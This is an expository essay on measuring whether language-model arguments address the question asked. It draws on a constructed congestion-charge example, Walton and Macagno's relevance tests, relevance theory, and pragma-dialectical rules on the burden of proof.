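# Measuring whether model-written arguments address the question at issue

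## What it means for an argument to miss the question

An argument misses the question when it supports a claim other than the one at issue. Its premises may be true and its reasoning sound, but it leaves the original question unsettled. Logicians have discussed this fault since antiquity under the name *ignoratio elenchi*, which textbooks usually translate as "irrelevant conclusion". Large language models can now write long, fluent arguments on almost any subject, so anyone who relies on these arguments needs a way to tell whether they address what the user asked.

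The *issue* is the specific question or disputed claim that an argument is supposed to help settle. A *standpoint* is a position on the issue that a party has put forward and must be ready to defend. A *relevance failure* is an argument, or part of one, that does not bear on the issue, whether or not its content is true.

### A constructed example

Suppose that a city official puts this question to a language model: "Will the proposed congestion charge reduce road deaths in this city within three years?" (A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a crowded district at busy hours.) The case is constructed, and so is the model's answer, which makes one point in each of five paragraphs:

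- (A) Road deaths are a grave harm.
- (B) Traffic fell after another city introduced a similar charge.
- (C) The revenue from the charge would pay for buses.
- (D) Car dealers fund the opponents of the charge.
- (E) The city should therefore adopt the charge.

The official could check every factual claim and find no error, and every paragraph relates to the charge or to road deaths. But the official still has no idea whether to expect fewer deaths.

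Paragraph A gives a reason to care about the answer. Paragraph B comes closest to answering the question, since fewer cars could mean fewer collisions. But emptier streets also let the remaining drivers go faster, and some people who give up their cars may switch to motorcycles. The argument needed to include the net effect of these changes and a reason to expect the same result in this city within three years. Paragraph C is less relevant, because new buses might draw people out of their cars, but the answer never connects them with deaths or the deadline. Paragraph D is about motives, and a campaign funded by car dealers can be right about road safety. Paragraph E answers a different question, which is whether the council should adopt the charge. A council could reasonably adopt a charge for cleaner air while expecting no change in deaths, or reject one that would save lives because it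 cost too much.

The answer looks respectable because its parts are coherent. ICAR's *Relevance*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, distinguishes internal relevance, which is an argument's relevance to its own conclusion, from external relevance, which is the conclusion's relevance as an answer to the question under debate. Paragraphs A to C lend some support to E, so the answer does tolerably well on internal relevance, but it fails on external relevance. The entry gives the example of a student who asks for a higher grade because three more points would prevent a failed exam. That consequence is real, but it doesn't help answer the question of what grade the work deserved.

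A model may suggest that adoption is the better question because it is what the council really has to decide, but it should still answer the official's question or say plainly that it cannot. In the constructed case, the official has authority over the question and has named an outcome, a place and a period. The teacher has the same authority in the case of the grade. ICAR notes that disputes over what the question is are common in ordinary argument, where nobody has that authority and each side tries to define the question and dismisses the other's answer as beside the point.

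### Being on topic and being of use

A text has *topical relevance* when it shares subject matter with the issue. It has *probative relevance* when someone could use it as a step in proving or disproving the claim at issue.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Ignoratio Elenchi*, shows that a premise can share a topic with a conclusion without supporting it. He assigns to each statement the set of topics it is about, and calls two statements related if their sets overlap. "Bananas are yellow" and "Bananas are nutritious" are related because both concern bananas. Walton then applies the definition to a textbook case. The Canadian senator Paul Martin took offence at a novel that called the city of Windsor as grimy as Detroit, and replied that Windsor had one of the best flower parks in Canada, fine schools, and hard-working, tolerant people. Every premise is related to the conclusion that Windsor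 is not grimy, because every premise is about Windsor. The flower park is some evidence against the charge, but the schools and the citizens are not, since a grimy city can have both.

Walton considers rescuing the definition by leaving out the name of the city, so that "has fine schools" no longer shares a topic with "is not grimy". He allows that this may explain what went wrong in the senator's reply, but he points to examples from the medieval logician William of Sherwood in which the topics overlap completely and the argument is still bad. Shared subject matter is therefore too weak a test, and all five paragraphs on the congestion charge would pass it.

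Walton's later book, *Relevance In Argumentation* (2004), similarly distinguishes topical from "material" relevance. In one example, a legislator supports a particular housing bill by arguing that all people deserve decent housing. The speech and the bill are both about housing, but nobody in the chamber disputes the general principle. For Walton, an argument is materially relevant to such a debate only if it is strong enough to shift the balance of considerations in the vote. This standard is stricter than probative relevance because it excludes evidence that supports the conclusion only slightly. Probative relevance is easier for graders to separate from an argument's strength.

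### Other faults that look similar

People sometimes call an argument "irrelevant" when they mean that it is false, weak or too long. Comparing arguments about the same subject shows how these faults differ from irrelevance.

| Fault | An instance on the congestion charge | Where the trouble lies |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "A neighbouring city's charge cut road deaths by a third in two years", when that city's records show no fall | The claim would bear directly on the issue if it were true |
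| Invalid inference | "Every charge that cuts road deaths also cuts traffic. This charge will cut traffic, so it will cut road deaths" | The conclusion is the right one, but it does not follow: some charges may cut traffic and nothing else |
| Weak argument | "One city recorded two fewer road deaths in the year after it introduced a charge" | The evidence concerns the right outcome, but chance could easily produce so small a change |
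| Wordiness | A good estimate of the effect on deaths, repeated four times | The issue gets its answer and the reader loses time |
| Relevance failure | "Road deaths are a grave harm" | The statement is true and gives no help in predicting the number of deaths |

Informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, has a standard set of tests, which are roughly whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Many systems take these requirements from the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry. Premises are acceptable when they are true or otherwise reasonable to rely on, relevant when they give any support to the conclusion, and sufficient when they give enough. About thirty years after the scheme appeared, Blair reviewed criticisms of it in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency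 Today* and concluded that the three tests still have a place, though "in much-modified roles".

If a relevant premise is one that gives any support, then an irrelevant premise gives none, and for a single premise and a single conclusion, irrelevance is roughly the extreme case of weakness. But a whole argument can be strong and still miss the question, as the congestion-charge answer would even if its case for E were much stronger. More evidence that the charge would improve the buses, ease traffic and pay for itself would strengthen the recommendation without affecting the forecast of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry likewise describes ignoratio elenchi as misdirection rather than weak inference. In its example, a sound argument that Calgary is not the biggest city in Canada does not refute the claim that it is the fastest-growing.

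### From Aristotle to the rag-bag

The idea began as a rule for a debating game in which one person maintained a thesis and another asked questions, trying to use the answers to prove the thesis's contradictory. Such a proof was called a refutation, in Greek an *elenchos*. In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle says that the questioner must contradict the same attribute, in the same respect, relation, manner and time, using premises that the answerer has granted. Showing that a thing is double in length but not in breadth produces only an apparent contradiction. The constructed answer makes much the same mistake when it addresses traffic instead of deaths.

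In a second passage, Aristotle discusses conclusions that come very close to the point at issue. If the point concerns a doublet, he writes, the arguer should draw a conclusion about a doublet and not about a cloak. Even if the two words name the same garment, the arguer has not proved the point until a further question establishes that they mean the same. Paragraph B lacks a similar step. It does not show how less traffic leads to fewer deaths, though it may well be possible to do so.

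Scholars read Aristotle's category of ignoratio elenchi in two ways. On the narrow reading, it is one of thirteen fallacies, a good deduction whose conclusion is not the contradictory of the thesis. On the broad reading, it covers all the fallacies, since each breaks some part of the definition of a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Aristotle seems to favour the broad reading, so the category risked absorbing the other fallacies even in the text that introduced it.

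Later writers broadened the category of ignoratio elenchi. Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826) included in it the unfair use of appeals to authority, to popular feeling and to an opponent's circumstances. By 1961, Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic*, a very widely used textbook, classed thirteen of its eighteen informal fallacies as fallacies of relevance. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) attacked the whole textbook tradition and complained that this category "can be stretched to cover virtually every kind of fallacy" (quoted in Žagar's *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, 2021). Walton reports Hamblin's further point that calling irrelevance a fallacy helps nobody until someone defines relevance, and himself adds that the category had become a "rag-bag" for arguments whose fault the author could not identify. Lander University's *Ignoratio Elenchi*, a page of notes for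 a logic course, still uses the term as a "catch-all" for irrelevant arguments that fit no other heading.

Hamblin's complaint matters for measuring relevance because two graders who both write "irrelevant" may have noticed different faults, and their agreement would then mean little. In *Classification of Fallacies of Relevance*, Walton defines the central case more tightly. A critic must be able to identify the conclusion that the premises actually support, identify the conclusion that the arguer had to support, and show that they differ. Copi's prosecutor, who argues at length that murder is a horrible crime when the job is to show that the defendant committed murder, fits this definition. So does the answer that ends in paragraph E. Walton uses a separate category, the red herring, for talk that leads away from the issue without reaching a definite conclusion. He later developed a method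 for tracing whether a line of argument can reach the point in dispute.

### Who does the grading, and why length gets in the way

Language models now grade much of the text that other models write. A *model judge* is a language model asked to rate a text or choose the better of two. The person running the evaluation gives it the question, the answers and grading instructions, and gets back a score or a verdict much faster than human graders could provide one.

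A *reward model* is a model trained to score answers, often using many pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers then use its scores to train another model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the reward model gave high scores to answers like A to E, the other model would therefore learn to produce more of them.

A *debate protocol* is a set of rules under which models argue opposing sides and a human or machine judge decides between them. One debater might argue that the congestion charge will reduce deaths within three years, and the other that it will not. Each is meant to expose the flaws in the other's case, including any irrelevance. Whether this works depends partly on the rules, which must specify, among other things, who has the burden of proof (the obligation to support a claim).

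A relevance failure is fairly easy to spot in a short answer. The five points above look thin in a list, but they would look much better at three thousand words. One reason is that topical overlap, as Walton points out, is not transitive. "Bananas are yellow" shares a topic with "There are two bananas on my desk", which shares a topic with "2+2=4", but the first and last statements have nothing in common. A long text can move in the same way from road deaths to the charge, then to its revenue, then to bus timetables, with every paragraph following naturally from the one before.

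Readers also have good reason to be patient, because an opening paragraph on the gravity of road deaths might lead to a relevant point. In Walton's discussion of meetings, a speaker who meets the objection "That's irrelevant!" can reply that the point will become relevant later, and a fair chairman will sometimes allow it. A chairman can interrupt to ask how a point is relevant, but the reader of a finished text has to wait until the end and remember which points never became relevant. Walton also describes how side issues use up the time available for the main one, with the filibuster as the extreme case. In written answers, side issues use up the limited attention of a grader who has fifty long answers to read.

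Good prose also makes it harder to tell whether an argument addresses the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, cautions that grace, fluency and seriousness of manner are not necessarily marks of truth. They are not marks of relevance either, and language models produce them easily.

None of this matters much where an answer key exists, because a grader can compare a calculation's result with the correct number, or run a program against tests, and ignore any digressions. The congestion charge is harder to grade. In three years the city will have a count of its road deaths, but that is too late for the decision and doesn't show how many people would have died without the charge. Many questions in philosophy and policy never produce even that much evidence, so a grader has to rely on judgements of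 the argument itself, such as experts' ratings of how well a critique answers a position.

Insisting on a direct answer helps a little. If the official had demanded a yes or a no, it would have been obvious that the five paragraphs gave neither. But the model could fix that by adding "Yes" at the top and changing nothing else. The response would then address the question, and the forecast might even be correct, but the five paragraphs would still not give the official adequate reason to believe it.

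## Walton's test of whether an argument leads to the conclusion at issue

A grader who suspects that a paragraph misses the question can ask what further claim a reader who accepted everything in it would have reason to accept. The grader can then ask whether a few more steps would lead from there to the claim at issue. Walton turned these questions into a procedure in *Dialectical Relevance in Persuasion Dialogue* (1999). He and the argumentation theorist Fabrizio Macagno later extended it with diagrams and software.

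### Persuasion dialogue and its four requirements

The procedure relies on a simplified model of a conversation called a *persuasion dialogue*, in which a proponent tries to get a respondent to accept a particular proposition, the proponent's thesis. The respondent may have to prove an opposing thesis or only cast doubt on the proponent's case. The parties settle what the theses are before they start to argue. Each party also has a *commitment set*, a running list of the propositions it has accepted. Asserting a proposition adds it to the list, and the rules of the particular dialogue determine when a party may remove it.

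Walton sets four requirements for a successful argument in such a dialogue:

- R1: The respondent accepts the premises.
- R2: Every inference in the chain has a correct structure.
- R3: The chain ends in the proponent's own thesis.
- R4: Nothing except arguments of this kind counts towards the proponent's goal.

R1 concerns whether a premise is accepted, not whether it is true, so a proponent may use a premise that both parties wrongly believe. Under R2, a correct structure can be a rule of deductive logic or an *argumentation scheme*, a looser pattern such as inferring that something happened because a witness reports it. R4 excludes other ways of persuading the respondent, such as rousing an audience's feelings. Walton offers these four as minimum conditions and expects a full theory to add more.

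R3 is the core of Walton's account of relevance. He separates where an argument starts, which R1 covers, from where it leads, which R2 and R3 cover. An argument can therefore be relevant even if its premise is false, and starting from a premise that everyone accepts doesn't guarantee that it leads to the conclusion at issue.

### Chaining forward and backward

Walton calls his test *argument extrapolation*. It uses the ordinary idea of a chain of inferences. From "A" and "if A then B", a reasoner infers B, and from "B" and "if B then C", the reasoner infers C. The conclusion of one step serves as a premise of the next. A critic applies the test as follows:

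1. Establish what kind of dialogue the parties are having and what thesis the arguer has to prove.
2. Write down the premises and conclusion of the argument under suspicion.
3. Chain forward from that argument, asking what its conclusion could in turn support.
4. Chain backward from the thesis, asking what would be enough to establish it.
5. Check whether the two chains meet.

Walton's main example is the housing-bill speech, which he took from Copi's textbook. A critic who chains forward from "decent housing for everyone is desirable" gets to something like "the legislature should do something about housing". The backward chain starts from "members should vote for this bill". Copi says a speaker could establish this by showing that the bill would provide decent housing and would do so better than any practical alternative. The speech contains nothing about what the bill would do, so the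 two chains do not meet.

But a defender of the speech could easily connect it to the bill by adding the premise that the bill is the best available means of housing everyone. If housing everyone is also desirable, then the legislature should adopt the bill, so the speech now seems to satisfy R3. Walton raises this difficulty and concludes that R3 may be incomplete. The legislator has argued only that housing everyone is desirable, which nobody in the chamber doubts, and not that the bill is the best means, which its opponents do doubt. If the members instead agreed that the bill was the best means but disagreed about whether housing was a proper goal, the same speech would be relevant.

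Walton therefore adds that an argument must have a *probative function*, meaning it uses premises the respondent accepts, or can come to accept, to remove a doubt about the conclusion. This makes the test stricter than asking whether someone could use a premise as a step. It also requires a grader to know or guess what the intended reader already believes. Two graders with different readers in mind could reach different verdicts on the same paragraph without either misreading it.

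### Comparing two graphs

Walton and Macagno (2016), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Relevance*, present a more visual version of the test. Earlier theorists used *profile of dialogue* to mean a tree diagram of the ways a reasonable conversation could continue. Walton and Macagno build their profiles from argument graphs, in which boxes stand for propositions, circles stand for arguments that connect them, and a plus or minus sign marks each argument as for or against. The ultimate conclusion is at the root.

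The analyst draws two graphs. The *descriptive graph* represents the argument as the text gives it. The *normative graph* represents how the argument should have gone, including premises that the text left out. The analyst can then compare the two to locate the gap and suggest a repair. The analyst can do this by hand, but the format comes from the Carneades Argumentation System, a program whose "Find Arguments" assistant searches for chains of argument leading to a conclusion the user chooses.

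In one of their examples, a friend remarks that Brand X coffee tastes better than Brand Y. Someone replies that the friend is mistaken, because the company that makes Brand X also made a product that killed thousands of children. The descriptive graph has "X tastes better than Y" at its root. The friend's word supports that claim, and the reply attacks the friend's word. That attack would need several more steps. A person who ignores the company's record would have to be an unreliable judge of the company, therefore an unreliable judge of its coffee, and therefore someone whose opinion on taste deserves less weight. A listener could reasonably reject each of these steps.

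For the normative graph, Walton and Macagno change the root to "it is a good idea to buy Brand X". The taste of the coffee is now a reason in favour and the children's deaths are a reason against. The deaths matter here because a decision to buy depends on the buyer's values as well as on the product, and a buyer may care about giving money to such a company. This explains why the reply sounded reasonable, but the reply is still irrelevant because the friend's claim was about taste, which the deaths do not affect. An answer that recommends a congestion charge to an official who asked for a forecast switches the question in the same way.

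The graphs also show where Senator Martin's defence of Windsor went wrong. Each premise about the city needed a generalisation to connect it to the conclusion "Windsor is not grimy". Most people would accept, allowing for exceptions, that a city with one of the country's best flower parks is probably not grimy, but hardly anyone would accept the same generalisation about a city with fine schools, or one with hard-working and tolerant people. The analyst can add these last two generalisations to the graph, but they are not among the audience's shared beliefs, so those two lines of argument do not reach the conclusion.

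Walton and Macagno use such cases to distinguish several ways in which a proposition can bear on a conclusion:

- *Direct relevance*: a single argument runs from the proposition to the conclusion.
- *Indirect relevance*: the proposition reaches the conclusion through a chain, in which the conclusion of one argument is a premise of the next.
- *Conditional relevance*: the proposition supports the conclusion only in combination with a further, unstated premise.

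In a courtroom example of indirect relevance, a prosecutor wants a witness to testify that the defendant stood looking at a bank a week before someone robbed it. The defence objects, and the judge asks where the testimony is going. The prosecutor answers with a chain of inferences: the defendant was looking at the bank to study it, was studying it to plan a robbery, and so is more likely to have committed the robbery. The judge allows the testimony. The flower park example is conditionally relevant because it needs the generalisation about parks and grime.

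Conditional relevance is in tension with the 1999 account, in which Walton treated the falsity of premises as a separate fault. The 2016 paper concludes that a false premise can make an argument irrelevant. The two positions are compatible if the second applies only to connecting premises, which link the argument to the question. The senator's premise about Windsor's schools has no bearing on grime, whether it is true or false. It would become relevant if cities with fine schools tended to be clean. A grader should treat a connecting premise the same way whether or not the arguer states it. Otherwise a model could make any paragraph relevant by asserting a false link between it and the question.

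### Relevance to a listener

Linguists often use "relevance" to mean something quite different. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) call a sight, memory or remark relevant to a person when processing it makes a worthwhile difference to that person's picture of the world, for example by answering a question or correcting a mistake. Other things being equal, it is more relevant if it brings a larger benefit or takes less effort to process.

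In Wilson and Sperber's example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully say "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken" or "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46". All three are relevant to Mary, but the second is the most relevant. She can draw more conclusions from it than from the first, and the third gives her the same information only after she does some arithmetic. Wilson and Sperber intend their notion of relevance for comparisons like these and do not try to assign numbers to it.

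This account explains much about how people understand each other, but it does not identify arguments that miss the question. Walton and Macagno point out that news of the children's deaths is highly relevant in this sense to a coffee drinker who had not heard of them. The news changes what the drinker believes about the company but does not show which coffee tastes better. An official might likewise find it useful to learn that car dealers fund the opponents of the congestion charge. If evaluators ask people whether an answer was "relevant", some may instead judge whether it was interesting and easy to read.

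The two notions partly overlap. Telling people what they already firmly believe barely changes their picture of the world, and Walton objects to the housing speech for much the same reason. But he looks for a change in belief about one designated conclusion, whereas Wilson and Sperber count any worthwhile change.

### The congestion charge as a graph

The official's question supplies the ultimate conclusion, T: "The proposed charge will reduce road deaths in this city within three years." An answer could argue for or against T. Chaining backward from T shows that a case for it needs evidence that the charge will change how people travel in this city, that this change will lower deaths even after accounting for faster driving and extra motorcycles, and that the reduction will come within three years. The next step is to chain forward from each paragraph of the answer.

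| Paragraph | Where it leads | What it would need in order to reach T |
|---|---|---|
| A: road deaths are a grave harm | Reducing them is a worthwhile aim | No plausible link, since the gravity of deaths does not predict their number |
| B: traffic fell after another city's charge | Traffic will probably fall here too | Similarity between the cities, and evidence that lighter traffic would lower deaths overall in time |
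| C: revenue would pay for buses | The city could run more buses | Drivers who switch to those buses soon enough, and then the same evidence about deaths as B |
| D: car dealers fund the opponents | The opponents have a financial motive | A claim by the opponents about deaths, which their motive would make less credible |
| E: the city should adopt the charge | The council should vote for it | No plausible link, since a recommendation is not evidence about its effects |

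The finished graph has two roots, T and E. Solid arrows run from A, B and C to E because these paragraphs give some reason to adopt the charge. D has a fainter arrow to E because it at most weakens the opposition. Dotted arrows show links missing from the answer. One runs from B to a box marked "traffic will fall in this city", and others run from C through "more people will take the bus" to the same box. A final dotted arrow runs from that box to T, but this link needs the evidence about deaths, which is missing. B is therefore indirectly and conditionally relevant to the official's question, and so is C, through one more step.

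Another arrow could run from T to E, but not from E to T, because an expected fall in deaths, together with A, would be an excellent reason to adopt the charge. Reitan (2024), in *Relevance in Arguments*, treats relevance as having a direction, so a premise can bear on a conclusion without the conclusion bearing on the premise. The answer is easy to mistake for a good one, perhaps because the forecast would belong in a case for the charge, and a reader who sees that case may assume it includes the forecast.

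D resembles a case that Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, takes from Walton. Wilma argues that reports of acid rain are exaggerated, and Bob replies that she sits on the board of a coal company. Macagno accepts that a concern about bias can be reasonable, but he judges Bob's reply fallacious in a persuasion dialogue because it ends the discussion of the evidence by questioning Wilma's motives. Bob was at least answering a claim about acid rain, but the constructed answer mentions no claim by the opponents about road deaths that their motives could cast doubt on.

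Even a complete path would not guarantee that a paragraph supports T. Relevance can fail to pass along a chain when each step is only probable, though Reitan assumes otherwise. Suppose a survey finds that many commuters would respond to the charge by switching from cars to motorcycles. The survey is evidence that car traffic will fall, and a fall in car traffic is ordinarily evidence that deaths will fall. But the survey is not evidence that deaths will fall, and it may well be evidence that they will rise. A critic who checks the links one at a time will miss this, which is one reason to consider measures based directly on the probability of the final answer.

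### How much the analyst decides

The ease of repairing the housing speech points to a general weakness, which is that an analyst who adds enough unstated premises can connect almost anything to almost anything. Walton and Macagno discuss a real attempt from the Canadian House of Commons. During a debate on amendments to the Family Allowances Act, a member attacked the government for leaving a million cans of substandard tuna on the shelves. The Acting Speaker asked why the House was debating tuna fish. The member replied that both matters affected the health and welfare of Canadians, and later spoke of struggling families who were "often surviving on tuna". This loosely connected the tuna to the bill, but the member offered no evidence for the remark about families, and the Speaker let it pass.

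Walton and Macagno reply by restricting the premises an analyst may add. These should come from what the audience accepts or from common knowledge, which is why the flower park example passes the test and the fine schools example fails. An analyst could also reasonably hold arguers to whatever premises their arguments require. According to *The pragmatics of argumentation* (2012), a speaker who offers "Dr XY said so" as an argument is committed to Dr XY being an expert in the field. On this view, a critic can add the missing premise about tuna to the member of parliament's argument and then ask for evidence of it.

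Another reply is to treat relevance as a matter of degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Macagno (2018), in *Assessing relevance*, proposes to measure "inferential distance" by how many steps an argument needs, what kinds of argumentation scheme the steps use and how acceptable the unstated premises are. *Assessing Dialectical Relevance Using Argument Distance* (2021) develops the idea into an algorithm that helps a user judge whether a charge of irrelevance is justified. Degrees suit these examples better, since the tuna can be less relevant than the flower park without being wholly irrelevant. But counting steps is not very informative by itself, because the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the reasoning. An analyst could present paragraph B as one step from another city's traffic to this city's deaths, or as five. The measure therefore has to depend mostly on how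 acceptable the unstated premises are.

Unfinished arguments are also hard to judge, because they may still reach the conclusion at issue. In a trial, for example, Walton says the judge has to estimate whether a lawyer's line of questioning could still lead to the lawyer's thesis. The problem largely disappears once the argument is over. Walton tests his method on the transcript of a 1993 Canadian debate about a bridge to Prince Edward Island, in which the member Jim Fulton attacked Prime Minister Kim Campbell for having smoked marijuana. Fulton was suggesting that the leading parties habitually disdained the law, and that their failure to assess the bridge's environmental impact also showed this. Walton grants that the attack fits this wider theme, but he finds nothing in the whole debate that makes it a reason for or against any of the amendments under discussion.

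The evidence in such a case is negative, since the critic has to search the entire text and report that no connection exists. A critic can do this with a finished answer from a language model, but has to wait until the last turn of an exchange between two models. A judge who interrupts the exchange before then has to guess whether a connection will appear, as a judge in a courtroom does.

The choice of the ultimate conclusion matters even more, as the coffee example shows. Walton and Macagno trace their approach to Hermagoras of Temnos, a teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, who held that a persuasive speech needs one central proposition, the *stasis*. A person on trial for theft may deny taking the property, claim to own it or argue that taking it was justified. All three replies are relevant because they address the charge. Walton and Macagno admit that everyday conversations may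 have no such proposition. Political debates are hard to classify because they can combine persuasion, negotiation and deciding what to do. The classification affects which moves are relevant. Macagno notes that an indirect threat can be appropriate in a negotiation but does nothing to show that a disputed proposition is true.

When the issue is open to interpretation, a charitable analyst will tend to pick the conclusion that the argument supports best, which would defeat the purpose of the test. A grader who reads the five paragraphs first and infers the issue from them will probably arrive at E, and nearly everything in the answer will then look relevant. The grader should therefore write down T before reading the answer.

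Reitan objects to the whole approach. Walton's 2004 book develops its theory from cases in which somebody criticised an argument as irrelevant, and Reitan thinks this is backwards, because nobody can recognise irrelevance without already having some notion of relevance. Walton had faced a similar charge of circularity in 1999, over a rule from another theory of discussion that arguments must "relate to" a standpoint. He conceded the circularity but replied that the important thing is to give a precise account of either term. R3 at least begins to do this, and a person could understand it without knowing any fallacies. The fallacies serve mainly as test cases, so Reitan's objection counts more against the order of presentation than against the test.

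Reitan's own view raises a more practical problem. He argues that relevance depends on an argument's *warrant*, the principle that entitles someone to move from the evidence to the conclusion, and that warrants have nothing essential in common. An argument by analogy relies on a likeness between two cases, while an argument from a sample relies on a statistical method that has to suit the data. R3 specifies where a chain must end, but R2 doesn't specify what makes each link sound. A grader therefore has to know whether the two cities in paragraph B are alike in the ways that affect traffic, or, if the evidence is a survey of commuters, how the researchers chose them.

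### What a program would need

Walton suggested in 1999 that a simple persuasion dialogue could run on a computer, with a user trying to prove a thesis from the facts and rules that the system already held. The later Carneades assistant requires five kinds of input:

- the ultimate conclusion
- a graph of the premises and conclusions in the text
- the propositions to which the audience is committed
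- a knowledge base of facts and generally accepted propositions
- a set of argumentation schemes

The assistant first checks whether the audience already accepts the conclusion. If not, it looks for a chain of argument that leads to the conclusion and displays any it finds. If it finds none, it reports this and offers partial chains that might be useful.

Walton and Macagno predict that the assistant would find no path from Windsor's schools to the claim about grime, but they do not report running it on the example. They analysed all four of their main examples themselves and did not measure whether other analysts would draw the same graphs. Each example is only a few sentences long, not counting the context of the debate or trial. Testing a three-thousand-word answer would require extracting far more propositions before the search could begin. A language model could draft the graph, but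 it might supply too many missing links, and the assistant would then find paths that the text does not contain.

The knowledge base needs just as much care. If it contains "less traffic means fewer deaths", the program will find a path from paragraph B to T. If it also contains "emptier roads let drivers go faster, and faster crashes kill more people", the program will find a path against T as well, so B will be relevant but won't settle the matter. If it contains neither generalisation, the program will find no path from B, and B will look as irrelevant as the remark that road deaths are a grave harm.

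## Discussion rules and the burden of proof

What an argument has to show depends partly on who is arguing. A person who doubts that the congestion charge will save lives need not prove anything about road deaths, but someone who says that it will not save lives has made a forecast and must give some evidence for it. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the Dutch founders of an approach called *pragma-dialectics*, wrote rules of discussion that set out these obligations.

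### A critical discussion and its stages

Their model is the *critical discussion*, an idealised exchange in which the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by testing a standpoint against criticism. In the simplest case, a *protagonist* defends the standpoint and an *antagonist* doubts it. The exchange has four stages:

- *Confrontation*: the parties establish what they disagree about.
- *Opening*: they settle who will defend what, which rules apply and which propositions they both accept as starting points.
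- *Argumentation*: the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist questions them.
- *Concluding*: they decide whether the protagonist may keep the standpoint or has to withdraw it.

Van Eemeren (2017), in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*, presents this as an ideal, not a description of how people argue. To compare a real text with the ideal, an analyst first reconstructs the text by adding what the writer left implicit, reordering passages, giving equivalent phrases the same wording and deleting whatever is irrelevant. An evaluator measuring relevance should record the deletions, because the share of the text deleted is part of the result.

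The discussion model covers public commitments, not private beliefs. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, follow Hamblin in holding that people commit themselves by what they say, whether or not they believe it. An evaluator can therefore apply the rules to a language model's text without deciding whether the model believes anything.

### Three rules and how arguments break them

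Van Eemeren, in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, lists ten rules for critical discussion and defines a fallacy as a move that breaks one of them. In experiments, ordinary people's judgements of what is reasonable have largely agreed with the rules. Three of the ten bear directly on whether an argument addresses the issue:

- The *burden-of-proof rule*: a party who puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked.
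- The *standpoint rule*: an attack must concern the standpoint that the other party really put forward.
- The *relevance rule*: a party may defend a standpoint "only by advancing argumentation related to that standpoint".

Suppose that someone has forecast that the charge will reduce road deaths within three years.

| Failure | Rule it breaks | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the burden | Burden of proof | "It is obvious that the charge will save lives" |
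| Shifting the burden | Burden of proof | "Prove that it won't", said to someone who only asked for reasons |
| Straw man | Standpoint | "You claim that the charge will end road deaths, which is absurd" |
| Irrelevant argumentation | Relevance | "The revenue would pay for buses", with no link to deaths |
| Rhetoric in place of argument | Relevance | A moving account of one bereaved family, and nothing else |

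Evasion is harder to spot when the wording protects a standpoint from any criticism. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser give the example "The Frenchman is essentially intolerant", which a speaker can maintain no matter how many French people are tolerant. "A properly designed charge saves lives" is similar, since its defender can say that any charge that fails to save lives was badly designed.

The rules also separate faults that textbooks often group together as irrelevance. In 1970, the Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau told parliament that a government plane bound for Biafra would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, known for drinking, replied that it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. Hees could hardly continue after that. Van Eemeren classes Trudeau's joke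 under a different rule, the *freedom rule*, which says that neither party may prevent the other from stating standpoints or doubts. Paragraph D of the constructed answer, about the car dealers who fund the charge's opponents, also breaks this rule because it casts suspicion on people's motives. Graders can distinguish these faults by recording which rule a passage breaks.

An obvious weakness of the relevance rule is that its wording does not explain what "related" means. In *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation*, Van Eemeren and Grootendorst discuss separately how to identify relevance problems, so it would be unfair to judge the theory by this one phrase. Van Eemeren also argues that the rules are general but the criteria for applying them vary with the setting. For example, a lawyer in court can properly appeal to precedent, but a scientist could not do so in scientific work. A grader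 still needs some criterion, and can use argument extrapolation, Walton's test of whether an argument leads to the conclusion at issue.

A more serious gap is that the rules work only once somebody has established what the issue is, so they miss the fault in the constructed answer. That answer replaced the official's question with another one, which is a fault of the confrontation stage. The relevance rule doesn't catch this because it tests only internal relevance, on which the answer does tolerably well. The standpoint rule doesn't catch it either, because the official had asked a question and had no standpoint for the answer to distort.

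Prompts to language models often leave the standpoint, and sometimes the issue, unspecified. The official's question specifies the issue, but the model takes a standpoint only if it answers yes or no. "Discuss congestion charges and road safety" specifies neither. The burden-of-proof rule does not require a model to take a standpoint, so an answer that surveys the considerations without taking one breaks no rule, even if it does little to help the official.

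### A doubter, a denier and an adviser

For van Eemeren and Houtlosser, the burden of proof is the protagonist's obligation to defend a standpoint once the antagonist challenges it. If the antagonist then challenges a supporting reason, the protagonist must defend that reason too. Starting points that both parties accept need no defence. The protagonist has discharged the burden only after answering every relevant critical question the antagonist has asked, but does not have to answer objections that nobody has raised.

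Suppose a consultant asserts T, the claim that the charge will reduce road deaths in the city within three years, and cites the fall in another city's traffic as evidence. Three people respond.

The doubter who says "I see no reason to expect that" has no burden of proof, because they are not making a competing forecast. Pointing out that the evidence concerns traffic, not deaths, is enough to justify the doubt, at least until the consultant connects the two.

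The denier says, "The charge will not reduce road deaths within three years." The dispute is now *mixed*, meaning that the two parties hold opposing standpoints and each has to defend its own. Refuting the consultant's argument would not be enough, because a badly defended forecast can still come true. The denier needs evidence about deaths, perhaps showing that faster driving and extra motorcycles would cancel out the benefit of lighter traffic.

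The adviser says, "The city should adopt the charge." According to the communication scholar Fred Kauffeld, as reported in van Eemeren and Andone's *Argumentation and communicative practices*, people who make proposals owe reasons for them because the listener is entitled to presume that the proposal is not favourable. The adviser could meet this burden without mentioning deaths, by showing that the charge would clean the air at an acceptable cost. Establishing T would help but might not be enough, since the charge could have serious drawbacks.

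The same remark can therefore do different work for each of them.

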